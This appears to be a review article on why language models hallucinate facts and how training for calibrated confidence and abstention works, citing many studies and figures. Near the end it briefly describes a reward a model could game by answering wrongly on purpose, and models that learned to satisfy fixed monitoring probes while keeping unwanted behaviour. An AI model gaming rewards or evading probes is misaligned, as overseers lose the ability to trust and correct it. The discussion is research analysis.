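Barack Obama was born in Honolulu, but many texts mention him together with Chicago, where he made his career, so a model asked for his birthplace might answer "Chicago". *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to explain associated hallucinations, which are wrong answers driven by a strong learned link to the subject of the question. Unassociated hallucinations draw little on anything learned about the subject. For example, a model that has learned nothing about a Brenda Johnston might give her birthplace as Portland.

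To find both kinds among real errors, they gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 prompts asking for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. They then reran the prompts but blocked attention from the person's name, so that information about the person could not reach the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. A large change in the output probabilities meant that the answer depended on the name.

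They measured the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 bits for identical sets of probabilities and 1 bit for sets with no overlap. Suppose a model gives Chicago 90% and New York 10% when it can use Obama's name, but 10% and 90% when it can't. The divergence is then 0.53 bits. For an unknown person, the probabilities might move only from 30% and 70% to 20% and 80%, a divergence of 0.01 bits.

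The threshold was the average divergence for right answers. Wrong answers above it counted as associated, and the rest as unassociated. Llama gave 3,506 right answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones. Cheang and colleagues then divided the people into three groups by Wikipedia page views. These are Llama's results for the lowest and highest groups:

| | Least popular | Most popular |
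|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 5% | 52% |
| Associated hallucinations | 1% | 14% |
| Unassociated hallucinations | 94% | 34% |
| Associated share of all errors | about 1% | about 29% |

The last row is calculated from the others (1 out of 95 and 14 out of 48). Llama made half as many errors about the most popular people as about the least popular, but about 14 times as many associated hallucinations. Most of its errors about popular people were still unassociated.

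### Why detectors miss them

Cheang and colleagues tested how well several signals separate Llama's right answers from each kind of error. The results are AUROCs:

| Signal | Unassociated | Associated |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the hidden state of the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probe on the hidden state at the end of the prompt | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
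| Page views of the person | 0.87 | 0.48 |

When Llama has little information about a person, its hidden state at the end of the prompt mostly reflects the prompt's wording, so the states behind unassociated hallucinations resemble one another and are easy for a probe to recognise. The states behind associated hallucinations and those behind correct answers both vary from person to person, and the two groups overlap almost completely.

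The table also suggests that hidden states contain some information about errors that popularity doesn't explain. Page views alone separate right answers from unassociated hallucinations almost as well as the best probe does. But they can't separate right answers from associated hallucinations, where the best probe still reaches 0.69. Part of that 0.69 may come from the type of question, however, if Llama gets dates wrong more often than spouses, for example.

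Training a model to decline questions also misses most associated hallucinations. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to decline 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated hallucinations and to keep its answers to 1,000 it had got right. On new questions, it declined 82% of those that had led to unassociated hallucinations but only 28% of those that had led to associated ones, about the same as the 29.5% it declined among questions it had answered correctly. When they trained it on associated hallucinations instead, it still declined only 33% of the questions that had led to them.

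The choice of threshold affects these results. The threshold is an average for right answers, so many right answers must also fall below it and would count as unassociated under the same rule. A lower threshold would make associated hallucinations more common and perhaps easier to detect, but Cheang and colleagues tried only one. Blocking the name also tends to change confident answers more than uncertain ones, so the method may select wrong answers that look like right ones. Cheang and colleagues also directly disrupted the hidden states of the name and of the end of the prompt, and found that right answers and associated hallucinations again depended on these states to a similar extent. This supports their interpretation, although both tests disturb the same flow of information.

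Both models are also small, and Llama got only 29% of the facts right. A larger model would know more of them, and the share of associated errors among its remaining mistakes might be higher or lower. The evidence from larger models comes from studies that define the problem differently.

### When part of the question is familiar

A model can make the same kind of error about someone it knows nothing about if another part of the question is familiar. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained small models on biographies of invented people whose surnames predicted facts about them, much as a surname ending in "-kov" suggests a Russian birthplace. The chance that a surname determined the fact ranged from 0 to 90%. As this link grew stronger, the models more often relied on the surname to answer questions about people who weren't in the training text, and probes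 and other methods for detecting such errors became less accurate.

Wang and colleagues also trained models to reply "I don't know" about unknown people. When the surname link was strong, the models gave this reply less often for unknown people, and they also got fewer facts right about people they had been trained on. In most of these cases, they wrongly replied "I don't know" rather than stating a false fact. Presumably, a model that can rely on surnames learns less about individuals, so it has more difficulty distinguishing known people from unknown ones. The same problem occurred in models with 100 million parameters and models with a billion.

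They also prove that this conflict is hard to avoid in a much simpler kind of learning system. A system that learns general patterns becomes confident wherever a pattern is strong, even about the exceptions. A system that only memorises its examples avoids this problem but can't generalise to new cases.

To test real models, the researchers used SimpleQA, the set of hard factual questions. They measured how closely the question and the model's answer were linked in Wikipedia by dividing the number of articles that mention both by the number that mention either. GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3 gave higher confidence ratings to closely linked answers and repeated them more consistently. This is generally reasonable, because right answers are often closely linked to their questions too. But among the most closely linked answers from two open models with 20 and 30 billion parameters, most methods for detecting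 errors were barely better than guessing.

When asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020, a model answered the Association for Computing Machinery. The correct answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. In Wikipedia, the phrase "computer scientist" is about eight times as closely linked to the wrong society as to the right one (0.0785 versus 0.0099). Adve's name has almost no link to either (0.0006 and 0.0002). So the familiarity of her profession probably caused the error.

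In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) examined which wrong answers models give. They asked six models who directed films, who sang songs and where basketball players were born, and measured an answer's popularity by how many language editions of Wikipedia cover it. Depending on the topic, 40% to 70% of ChatGPT's wrong answers were more popular than the right ones. If popularity made no difference, one might expect about half, so the lower figures are no evidence of a preference for famous names. The wrong directors ChatGPT named were typically much less famous than the right ones, with a median of 5 language editions against 21. The preference was clear for birthplaces, where the median was 186 for the wrong cities and 75 for the right ones, and ChatGPT repeatedly named the same few cities.

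For films and songs, the models were more confident in a wrong answer if it often appeared in the same articles as the subject. The correlations ranged from 0.14 to 0.66 after Ni and colleagues accounted for the popularity of the subject and the answer. For birthplaces there was almost no relationship, perhaps because few articles mention both a player and a particular city. Right answers usually share more articles with the subject than wrong ones, so the number of shared articles can also help to detect errors. Adding it to the model's confidence raised the average AUROC from 0.84 to 0.88.

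Confident errors seem much more common when defined by consistency. In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan, A and colleagues (2026) asked models each question three times. When all three answers were wrong, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B gave the same wrong answer at least twice in 59% to 77% of cases, depending on the model and the set of questions. In Cheang and colleagues' study, only 16% of Llama's errors were associated with the subject. A model can repeat an answer for other reasons. One model answered three times that Masahito Noto, a Japanese footballer, plays baseball, perhaps because it linked his name to Japan and Japan to baseball.

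Disagreement between answers could not distinguish these repeated errors from correct answers (AUROC 0.40 to 0.55 for the same two models). Darshan and colleagues acknowledge that this is largely true by definition, because they selected these errors for their lack of disagreement. Repeated errors were also harder to detect from variation in the wording or meaning of the full replies, but those measures are closely related to agreement too.

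### Common facts that crowd out rare ones

*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that named Kim Jong Un when asked for a famous singer in North Korea. The link between North Korea and its leader was so strong that the word "singer" had too little effect on its answer.

To measure this, they trained models on pairs of artificial statements that share most of their tokens but end differently, as "Happy New Year" and "Happy Groundhog Day" do. One type of statement was between 2 and 100 times as common as the other. They counted how often a model gave the common ending where the rare one belonged, and divided this by how often it gave the common ending where it was correct. This error rate *R* rose with the logarithm of the ratio *P* between the two frequencies:

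*R* = α log(*P*/*P*₀)

Here α and *P*₀ are constants fitted to the results. Raising the ratio from 2:1 to 10:1 therefore adds as much to the error rate as raising it from 10:1 to 50:1. Errors were also more common in larger models and when the shared part of the statements was longer relative to the part that distinguished them.

The formula is incomplete because it depends only on the ratio of exposures. It predicts the same error rate for a fact with 10 exposures and a competitor with 1,000 as for a fact with 10,000 exposures and a competitor with a million. But a model is much more likely to learn a fact from 10,000 exposures than from 10.

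In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested whether models confuse similar people whose details they know. Each of their 2,925 questions describes a scientist in terms that fit two candidates, then adds a fact that rules one of them out. Error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37% for DeepSeek V3.2 with thinking turned off. Gemini had helped write the questions, which may have given it an advantage. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the wrong scientist 24% of the time at a low thinking setting and 6% at a high one.

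Hu and colleagues also asked about the deciding facts separately. In 61% of Claude's errors at the low setting, it answered both of these questions correctly, so it could recall the facts but failed to use them when choosing between two scientists. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, no model was wrong more than 3.4% of the time.

The models made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous scientist, so they were not simply choosing the more famous one. At the low setting, for example, Claude was wrong on 17% of these questions and 34% of the others. Hu and colleagues suspect that the errors come from links between particular scientists and particular awards, institutions or fields. They could not count these links in the models' training text, so this explanation is untested.

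The closest human parallel is a similar name that keeps coming to mind during a tip-of-the-tongue state, though such names probably don't cause the failure. But when Zhang and colleagues changed how common the competing statement was, the error rate changed too, so competition does cause errors in the models they trained. Associated hallucinations also differ from tip-of-the-tongue states because the model gives the wrong name as its answer, which makes them more like people's confident wrong answers to Koriat's deceptive questions.

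### The fan effect

Knowing many facts about a subject can also make each one harder to retrieve. John Anderson first measured this in 1974. People learned statements such as "The doctor is in the park" and later judged whether they had studied a given statement. They took longer when more of the studied statements shared its person or place. Psychologists call this the fan effect, after the links that fan out from each person or place.

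This suggests that fame can make facts about a subject harder to retrieve. Obama is linked to many cities, and each link could make it harder to find the right city. However, the fan effect slows correct responses, while an associated hallucination is an error. The fan effect also depends on the number of links, but a single strong competitor could be enough to cause an associated hallucination.

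Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2024) tested six models for the fan effect in *Large Language Model Recall Uncertainty is Modulated by the Fan Effect*. They put a list of birds or other items in the prompt and measured the probability each model gave to "present" and "absent" for a particular item. Mistral and SOLAR gave "absent" a lower probability for a typical bird, such as a robin, than for an unusual one. The other four models, including Llama 3, showed no significant effect.

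They then gave Mistral and SOLAR a list of 26 statements arranged in Anderson's pattern. Both models were less sure that a statement was absent from the list if its person appeared in several listed statements. Repeating the place had a weaker effect in Mistral and the opposite effect in SOLAR. Neither model showed a reliable effect for listed statements, whereas people show one for both studied and new statements.

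The resemblance is therefore partial. The models could also look back at the list, so the experiment doesn't test recall of facts learned in training. Roberts and colleagues say the effect may be too weak to cause recall failures. A better test would be to train models on invented people, with more facts about some than others, and then ask about one kind of fact that appeared equally often for each person.

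### Falsehoods that people repeat

People rate a statement as more likely to be true if they have seen it before, whether or not it is true. This is the illusory truth effect, which Hasher and colleagues reported in 1977. According to *CogBias* (2026), a later review put the average effect at half a standard deviation, and Fazio and colleagues found in 2015 that it occurs even when people know the statement is false. The usual explanation is that repetition makes a statement easier to process, and people take this ease as a sign of truth. *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (2023) says that more repetitions strengthen the effect and a longer delay weakens it. The effect disappears if people rate the statement's truth when they first see it.

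Repeating a claim in the prompt does not consistently make models rate it as truer. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) tested four models in a social media simulation. Gemma 3 4B rated repeated claims as truer, and Llama 3.1 8B rated them as slightly truer. GPT-5-nano did not, and was mildly sceptical of repeated content.

Repetition in training has a much larger effect. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and continued their training on text about 52 well-established facts. Some of the passages gave a plausible wrong answer, such as Marseille for the capital of France. These are the shares of false answers afterwards:

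| Passages with the false version | False answers |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or more | over 55%, and up to about 64% |

About 25% to 35% of answers were unclear throughout, so the models mostly switched from the right answer to the false one without becoming less definite. Answers about common, concrete facts shifted more than answers about specialised ones, which suggests that being well known does not protect a fact from this kind of error.

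Churina and colleagues compare this to the illusory truth effect, but only as an analogy. Their extra training text contained only these facts, and we should expect a model trained to predict text that is 90% false to reproduce the falsehoods. Participants in the human experiments usually see a statement only a few times, and they change their rating of it rather than replace what they know.

Models also don't simply repeat whatever people say most often. *TruthfulQA* (2021), a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, predicted that larger models would repeat these misconceptions more because they imitate their training text more closely. But *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) reports that models accept such myths less often than people do. The training text probably includes articles that debunk them.

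Models can favour a right answer even when it is no more frequent in the training data than a wrong one. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026), models trained on problems that each appeared once with a right answer and once with a wrong one tended to favour the right one. Right answers to problems can follow a shared rule that a model can learn, so this may not apply to arbitrary facts such as birthplaces.

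More training does not reliably fix these errors either. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tested models on true claims that sound false, such as the claim that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. During pretraining, the models switched back and forth between favouring what is true and what sounds true.

### Subject, fact or competitor?

An invented example shows why it matters which frequency one counts. Each row gives the number of training passages about one person:

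| Person | All passages | Passages with the birthplace | Passages with another city | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botanist | 3 | 1 | 0 | A different guess each time |
| Singer | 10,000 | 500 | 50 | The right city |
| Politician | 10,000 | 20 | 2,000 | The other city, with confidence |

The singer and the politician are equally well known, so page views can't show which birthplace the model will get wrong. The model is more likely to be confidently wrong about the politician's birthplace than the botanist's, even though the politician's appears 20 times as often.

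Confident errors therefore depend most on how often the competitor appears relative to the fact. The competitor doesn't have to be linked to the subject, since a surname or a profession can suggest it. The frequency of the subject mainly affects whether the model has anything to draw on, and so which kind of error it makes. The frequency of the fact is still the best single predictor of whether the answer will be right.

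The best evidence for this comes from Wang, Zhang and their colleagues, who changed the frequencies in the training text. Cheang, Ni and their colleagues found correlations, using Wikipedia as a stand-in for training text they could not count. None of these researchers varied all three frequencies separately. An experiment could do so by giving each invented person the same number of passages in total and the same number that state the birthplace, and varying only how many mention another city.

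## What follows for training models to be honest about what they know?

When a chatbot gives the wrong birthplace for the botanist, the right remedy depends on why the answer is wrong. There are four cases, and the honest reply is different in each:

| Case | What happens in the model | Honest reply |
|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | It never stored the birthplace | "I don't know" |
| Recall failure | It stored the birthplace, but the question doesn't bring it out | Think first, then answer or admit that no answer came |
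| Error without doubt | It produces a wrong town with no sign of doubt | The wrong town, stated plainly |
| Unstated doubt | Its internal signals point to a likely error, but it states a town flatly | "Possibly Lyon, but I'm not sure" |

A wrong answer can involve both a missing fact and unstated doubt, because what a model has stored is separate from whether it expresses doubt. For example, a model may never have stored a person's birthplace and may give no town a high probability, yet still name one without hedging.

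### Inaccurate or dishonest?

Only leaving out doubt about an answer is clearly a failure of honesty, because the reply then overstates how reliable the answer is. A missing fact or a recall failure leads to dishonesty only if an unqualified answer hides it. A wrong answer that the model had no doubt about is a failure of accuracy.

One objection is that unstated doubt isn't dishonest if only a probe can detect it. A brain scan might predict a person's mistakes better than the person can, but we wouldn't call the person dishonest for not reporting what the scan showed. Some evidence supports this view. For Llama 3.1 8B, a probe predicted errors well, while the model's stated confidence was no better than guessing. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Kumaran that a model's stated confidence predicts whether it will commit to an answer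 far better than whether the answer is right. If so, the stated number was not a report of doubt.

This objection may be right about blame, but it doesn't settle how to train a model. Xi and colleagues have shown that developers can train a model to express the uncertainty that a probe detects. A developer who could do this and chooses not to is responsible for a model that overstates its reliability.

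Others would call every unhedged wrong answer dishonest, because it misleads the user just as much whether or not the model's hidden states showed signs of doubt. If a developer knows that a model gets only a third of questions about obscure botanists right, the developer could train it to hedge on all of them, even when it shows no sign of doubt about a particular answer. The low accuracy is a good reason to hedge, and it gives frequency a practical use, since a rare name is itself evidence that the answer may be wrong. But if every unhedged error counts as dishonest, calling an answer dishonest no longer helps a developer decide whether the model needs more knowledge or better reports of its doubt.

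### Abstain, hedge, think or look it up

Declining to answer makes sense when the model hasn't stored a fact, because a guess would rarely be right. Declining wastes knowledge when the model has stored the fact and could still recall it. A hedge such as "probably Lyon, about 60%" keeps more of the information. Given that answer, a historian could start by searching the records in Lyon, while someone filling in an official form could leave the box blank. But the hedge helps only if answers given with 60% confidence are right about 60% of the time.

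Thinking longer can help a model recall a fact it has learned but cannot supply one it never learned, and it costs money. When Cao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 retry problems it had rated as doubtful, the average cost per problem rose from $0.29 to $0.78. Accuracy rose from 55% to 75% on hard programming problems but fell from 95.4% to 94.7% on easy ones. These problems test reasoning rather than recall, but extra thinking about a fact is also most useful when the first answer is likely to be wrong.

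Looking up the answer can help in all four cases, but a model that searches only when it shows doubt will not check its confident errors. Retrieved documents can also mislead. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested two small models on four sets of questions, with and without documents. With documents, Qwen2.5 7B's right answers rose from 23% to 39% and its wrong answers fell from 61% to 47%. Llama 3.1 8B's right answers rose from 32% to 38%, but its wrong answers also rose slightly, from 53% to 54%, because it declined fewer questions.

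### A score that makes abstaining worthwhile

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 1% chance of being right therefore scores better on average than abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues reviewed ten influential tests in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) and found only one that gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. Developers use these scores to choose between models, so the tests favour models that guess.

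In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues proposed telling the model a confidence threshold *t* along with each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *c*, the expected score for answering is

*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*c* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

This is positive only when *c* is greater than *t*, so answering pays only above the threshold. For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. If the model is 60% confident that the botanist was born in Lyon, and its confidence is well calibrated, answering earns 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average. It should abstain. With a lower threshold, the same model should answer:

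| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

The 2025 paper gives the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2, but the correct figure is 3, which the 2026 paper uses. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds, so a model with 70% confidence would answer when it should abstain.

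The rule rewards a model only if its confidence is accurate. In the earlier example of ten questions, the model got six right and was slightly overconfident. With a threshold of 0.5, it would score 6 − 4 = 2 by answering everything. Answering only the seven questions where its confidence was above 50% would raise the score to 5 − 2 = 3. With a threshold of 0.75, it would answer the four questions above 75%, get three right and one wrong, and score 3 − 3 = 0, the same as if it had answered none.

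### What abstaining costs

Suppose the model is 60% confident about the birthplace and the threshold is 0.75. It can abstain for 0 points or think first. Two times in three, thinking raises its confidence to 90%, and otherwise it finds that its answer was wrong and has no other. Its average confidence is still 60%, so thinking has only separated answers that are probably right from wrong ones. At 90% confidence, answering scores 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points on average, so thinking before deciding averages 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4 points.

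The same reasoning applies to a whole set of rare facts. Of 100 facts from rarely visited Wikipedia pages, Gemini 3 Pro recalled about 60 directly, had stored another 35 and lacked 5. Thinking recovered about 19 of the 35. With a penalty of 3, a model with these figures could do three things about the 40 facts it can't recall directly:

- It could abstain on all 40 and score 60.
- It could think, answer the 19 it recovers and abstain on the other 21, for a score of 79.
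- It could think and then answer all 40. It would get 19 right and 21 wrong, and its score would fall to 60 + 19 − 63 = 16.

Thinking therefore helps little unless the model can detect afterwards whether it has found the answer. The example is simplified, because the study counted a fact as recalled only if the model correctly answered four separate questions about it.

Models that rely on their own reports can also abstain too often in practice. Park and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 whether it knew the answers to trivia questions, and it said no to about 18% of them. It got 82% of those right when asked them directly, so it should have answered them even with a threshold of 0.75. GPT-5.2 said no to 7% and got 54% of those right, so with the same threshold it should have abstained on them.

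### Leading models under a stated penalty

Kalai and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models of late 2025 the 4,326 hard factual questions in SimpleQA. They then added a check in which the model answered twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. The table shows the results before and after the check, as percentages of all questions. The shares of wrong and declined answers are calculated from the published scores.

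| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 | 1 → 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 | 7 → 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 | 4 → 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 | 33 → 46 |

The check removed about two-thirds of the errors of Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok, but it also lowered the accuracy of all four models. A developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it. If each wrong answer loses 1 point, the check improves every model's score and raises GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.28 points per question.

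The remaining errors are ones on which the model's two answers agreed, so they resemble errors without doubt.

Kalai and colleagues also told the models how they would score the answers. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when it was told that only right answers would earn credit. It had declined a third of the questions by default, and it could evidently answer some of those. All four models scored better when the researchers announced a 1-point penalty than when they applied the same penalty without mentioning it. Grok improved most, from 0.02 to 0.22 points per question.

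The models abstained more as the announced penalty grew, but not enough. With a penalty of 3 or 9 points and no consistency check, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that, in practice, users rarely say how sure they want an answer to be. Their scoring also does not account for hedges such as "I would guess".

### Teaching models to say "I don't know"

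An early approach, R-Tuning (2024), trains a model on questions it can't answer, with "I don't know" as the correct reply. Wei and colleagues built their own version to compare with newer methods. They had the model answer each training question 256 times. If every answer was wrong, they replaced the right answer in the training data with "I don't know".

They also trained a model on the right answers to all the questions, including those it had failed 256 times. Comparing the two shows what happens when developers teach a model to answer questions about unfamiliar facts. The table below gives the average results for Llama 3.1 8B on the four sets of questions, without retrieved documents. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

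| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Share of given answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 38% |
| Right answers to every question | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% | 25% |
| "I don't know" for unknown facts (R-Tuning) | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 37% |
| Reward that treats abstaining as an error | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 37% |
| Reward that treats abstaining as neutral (TruthRL) | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 60% |

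Training on the right answer to every question stopped the model from abstaining, and three in four of its answers were wrong. This training teaches the model to always answer, even when it lacks the knowledge. Wei and colleagues also cite a finding by Kang and colleagues that such training can reinforce false answers, especially where the model is uncertain. Teaching a model new facts this way may also leave its judgment of what it knows out of date.

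R-Tuning more than halved the errors compared with that training, but it made the model decline many questions it could have answered. The untrained model got 32% of all questions right, and the R-Tuning model only 20%. The answers the R-Tuning model did give were right no more often than the untrained model's.

One weakness of R-Tuning is that it may label facts a model has stored as unknown. The study of hidden knowledge suggests that a model may have stored a fact even when it fails to produce it in hundreds of attempts. Training on such labels would teach the model to decline when it should think longer.

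### Rewarding the right to stay silent

Reinforcement learning lets the model try each question several times and makes responses with above-average rewards more likely, instead of showing it which questions to decline. Wei and colleagues' method, TruthRL, gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, which is Kalai and colleagues' rule with a threshold of 0.5.

Suppose the model responds to the botanist question once with a wrong town and once with "I don't know". If both responses earn −1, neither is above average and the model learns nothing from the comparison. If abstaining earns 0, it scores higher than the wrong town, and the model becomes more likely to abstain on such questions. But if a third attempt gives the right town, that answer earns more than abstaining, so the reward favours answering. TruthRL therefore doesn't need a fixed list of unknown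 facts.

TruthRL cut the share of questions Llama answered wrongly from 53% to 21%, while the share it answered correctly hardly fell. The trained model still gave two wrong answers for every three right ones, so it would have scored well below zero with a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer. That is expected, because the training never required more than 50% confidence to answer. With retrieved documents, the model answered 44% of questions correctly and 19% wrongly.

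Park and colleagues used a different reward, which depends on both the answer and a separate reply to the question of whether the model knows it:

| | Says it knows | Says it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 2 | 1 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 1 |

Without the extra point for a right answer, the reward would depend only on whether the two replies matched, and a model could earn full marks by answering wrongly on purpose and always saying that it didn't know. Park and colleagues created random variations of a model's parameters, scored each one, and moved the parameters towards the variations that scored well.

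After training, Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on trivia rose from 50% to 61%. Among questions it classified as known, the share it got wrong fell from 33% to 27%. Among those it classified as unknown, it still got 36% right, down from 41%. A user who accepted every "I don't know" from the trained model would therefore miss a correct answer in more than a third of those cases.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

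A reward can also apply to a stated percentage. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model give a confidence with each answer, and add a term based on the Brier score, a standard measure of how good a forecast is. With *y* = 1 for a right answer, *y* = 0 for a wrong one, and *q* for the stated confidence, the reward is

*y* − (*y* − *q*)²

If the model gives an answer with 60% confidence, it scores 0.84 when the answer is right and −0.36 when it is wrong. If its true chance of being right is 60%, its average score is 0.36. Overstating its confidence as 95% lowers that average to about 0.24.

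In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) consider a version of the threshold rule that gives 1 − *t* for a right answer and −*t* for a wrong one, where *t* is the threshold. They prove that the Brier-based reward is twice the average score a model would get across all thresholds if it answered whenever its stated confidence met the threshold.

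He et al. wanted a model that follows whatever threshold the user puts in the prompt. In an earlier attempt by Wu et al., the model behaved the same way at every threshold. He et al. trace this to a common step in reinforcement learning that divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of attempts. Suppose half the attempts at a question are wrong and half abstain. With a threshold of 0.5, the rewards are −1 and 0, and with a threshold of 0.9, they are −9 and 0. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation turns both pairs into −1 and 1, so the larger penalty has no extra effect.

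They removed the division. Because very large penalties could then dominate training, they also gradually scaled down the rewards at high thresholds, without changing when answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining. They trained two Qwen3 models on 30,000 questions, half of them mathematical. As the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the smaller model's abstention rate across eight tests rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%. The model responds to the threshold, but 81% is below the 90% requested.

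### Training a model to say what a probe reads

A more direct remedy for unstated doubt is to train the model to report the doubt that a probe detects. Xi and colleagues had Qwen3 14B answer trivia questions, write out its reasoning and state its confidence. A probe then estimated from the model's hidden states how likely each answer was to be right, and they replaced the stated confidence with this estimate. For example, when the model wrongly named York as the first British European City of Culture (it was Glasgow), they changed its confidence from 85% to 66%. They then trained the base version of the model on 10,000 of these edited responses, so the finished model can report its confidence without a probe.

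They measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. On three sets of questions that the model had not trained on, the results were:

| Source of the confidence in the training data | Calibration error |
|---|---|
| Original model, no further training | 0.542 |
| The model's own stated confidence | 0.522 |
| Share of right answers over repeated attempts | 0.227 |
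| Probe's estimate for each response | 0.113 |
| Probe's average estimate for each question | 0.099 |

The probe's estimates work better than the share of right answers, which is surprising because that share measures more accurately how well the model does on each training question. Xi and colleagues suggest that the probe's estimates are easier to learn because they depend only on information already in the hidden states. Most of the probe's advantage comes from questions that the model almost never gets right, where an unqualified answer does the most harm.

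The method doesn't fix errors a model makes without doubt. Xi and colleagues looked at multiple-choice questions on which the model chose the same wrong answer regardless of the order of the options. The probe still gave an average confidence of 0.67, and no other confidence measure fell below 0.65. Training models to decline to answer has the same problem. It worked for 82% of unassociated hallucinations but at most 33% of associated ones.

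*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) uses probes to provide the reward itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro used web search to check claims in long answers by Gemma 3 12B, and the researchers trained probes to predict Gemini's verdicts. When a probe flags a claim as probably false, Gemma must keep, retract or correct it, and other probes score the retraction or correction.

False claims fell by 58% when the probes kept running after training. Only 10 of those percentage points come from the trained model on its own. Another 35 come from the rest of the answer becoming more accurate when retractions and corrections are inserted as the model writes, and 13 come from the claims they repair. The trained model made as many claims as before, so it didn't improve by saying less. The probes caught 56% of false claims, and the model corrected or retracted 58% of those, or about a third of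 all false claims.

Computing the rewards with probes cost about $3,800 for the first 300 training steps, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having Gemini check every response. However, Gemini also judged the final results, so any mistakes it made consistently would have affected both the training and the test.

Training a model against a probe can make the probe unreliable. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found that models learned to satisfy fixed probes while keeping the unwanted behaviour, although newly fitted probes could still detect the behaviour. To guard against this, Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on an unchanged copy of the original model.

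### Does the training work for rare facts?

Kalai, Wei, He and their colleagues report results for whole sets of questions, without separating common facts from rare ones. A model could abstain sensibly on questions about famous people but guess the birthplace of every obscure person, and the guesses would barely affect its average score on a test with few questions about obscure people.

The nearest substitute is to compare sets on which a model knows many answers with sets on which it knows few. He and colleagues measured overconfidence as the amount by which accuracy falls short of the requested threshold, averaged over thresholds from 0 to 0.9. A model whose every answer was wrong would get 0.45. They also calculated an average score per question, on which abstaining every time earns 0. These are the results for their larger model, with 30 billion parameters, compared with the same model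 trained only to give right answers:

| Set of questions | Right when it must answer | Overconfidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 67% | 0.038 → 0.009 | 0.222 → 0.258 |
| AA-Omniscience | 20% | 0.265 → 0.209 | −0.198 → −0.015 |
| SimpleQA-Verified | 8% | 0.372 → 0.368 | −0.309 → −0.132 |

The model had an advantage on HotpotQA, since half the training questions came from it. On SimpleQA-Verified, a checked version of SimpleQA, the score improved because the model abstained more often. But overconfidence hardly changed, which implies that only about 9% of the answers it still gave were right, little better than the 8% when it had to answer every question. The training taught the model to answer fewer of these questions, but not to recognize which ones it could get right.
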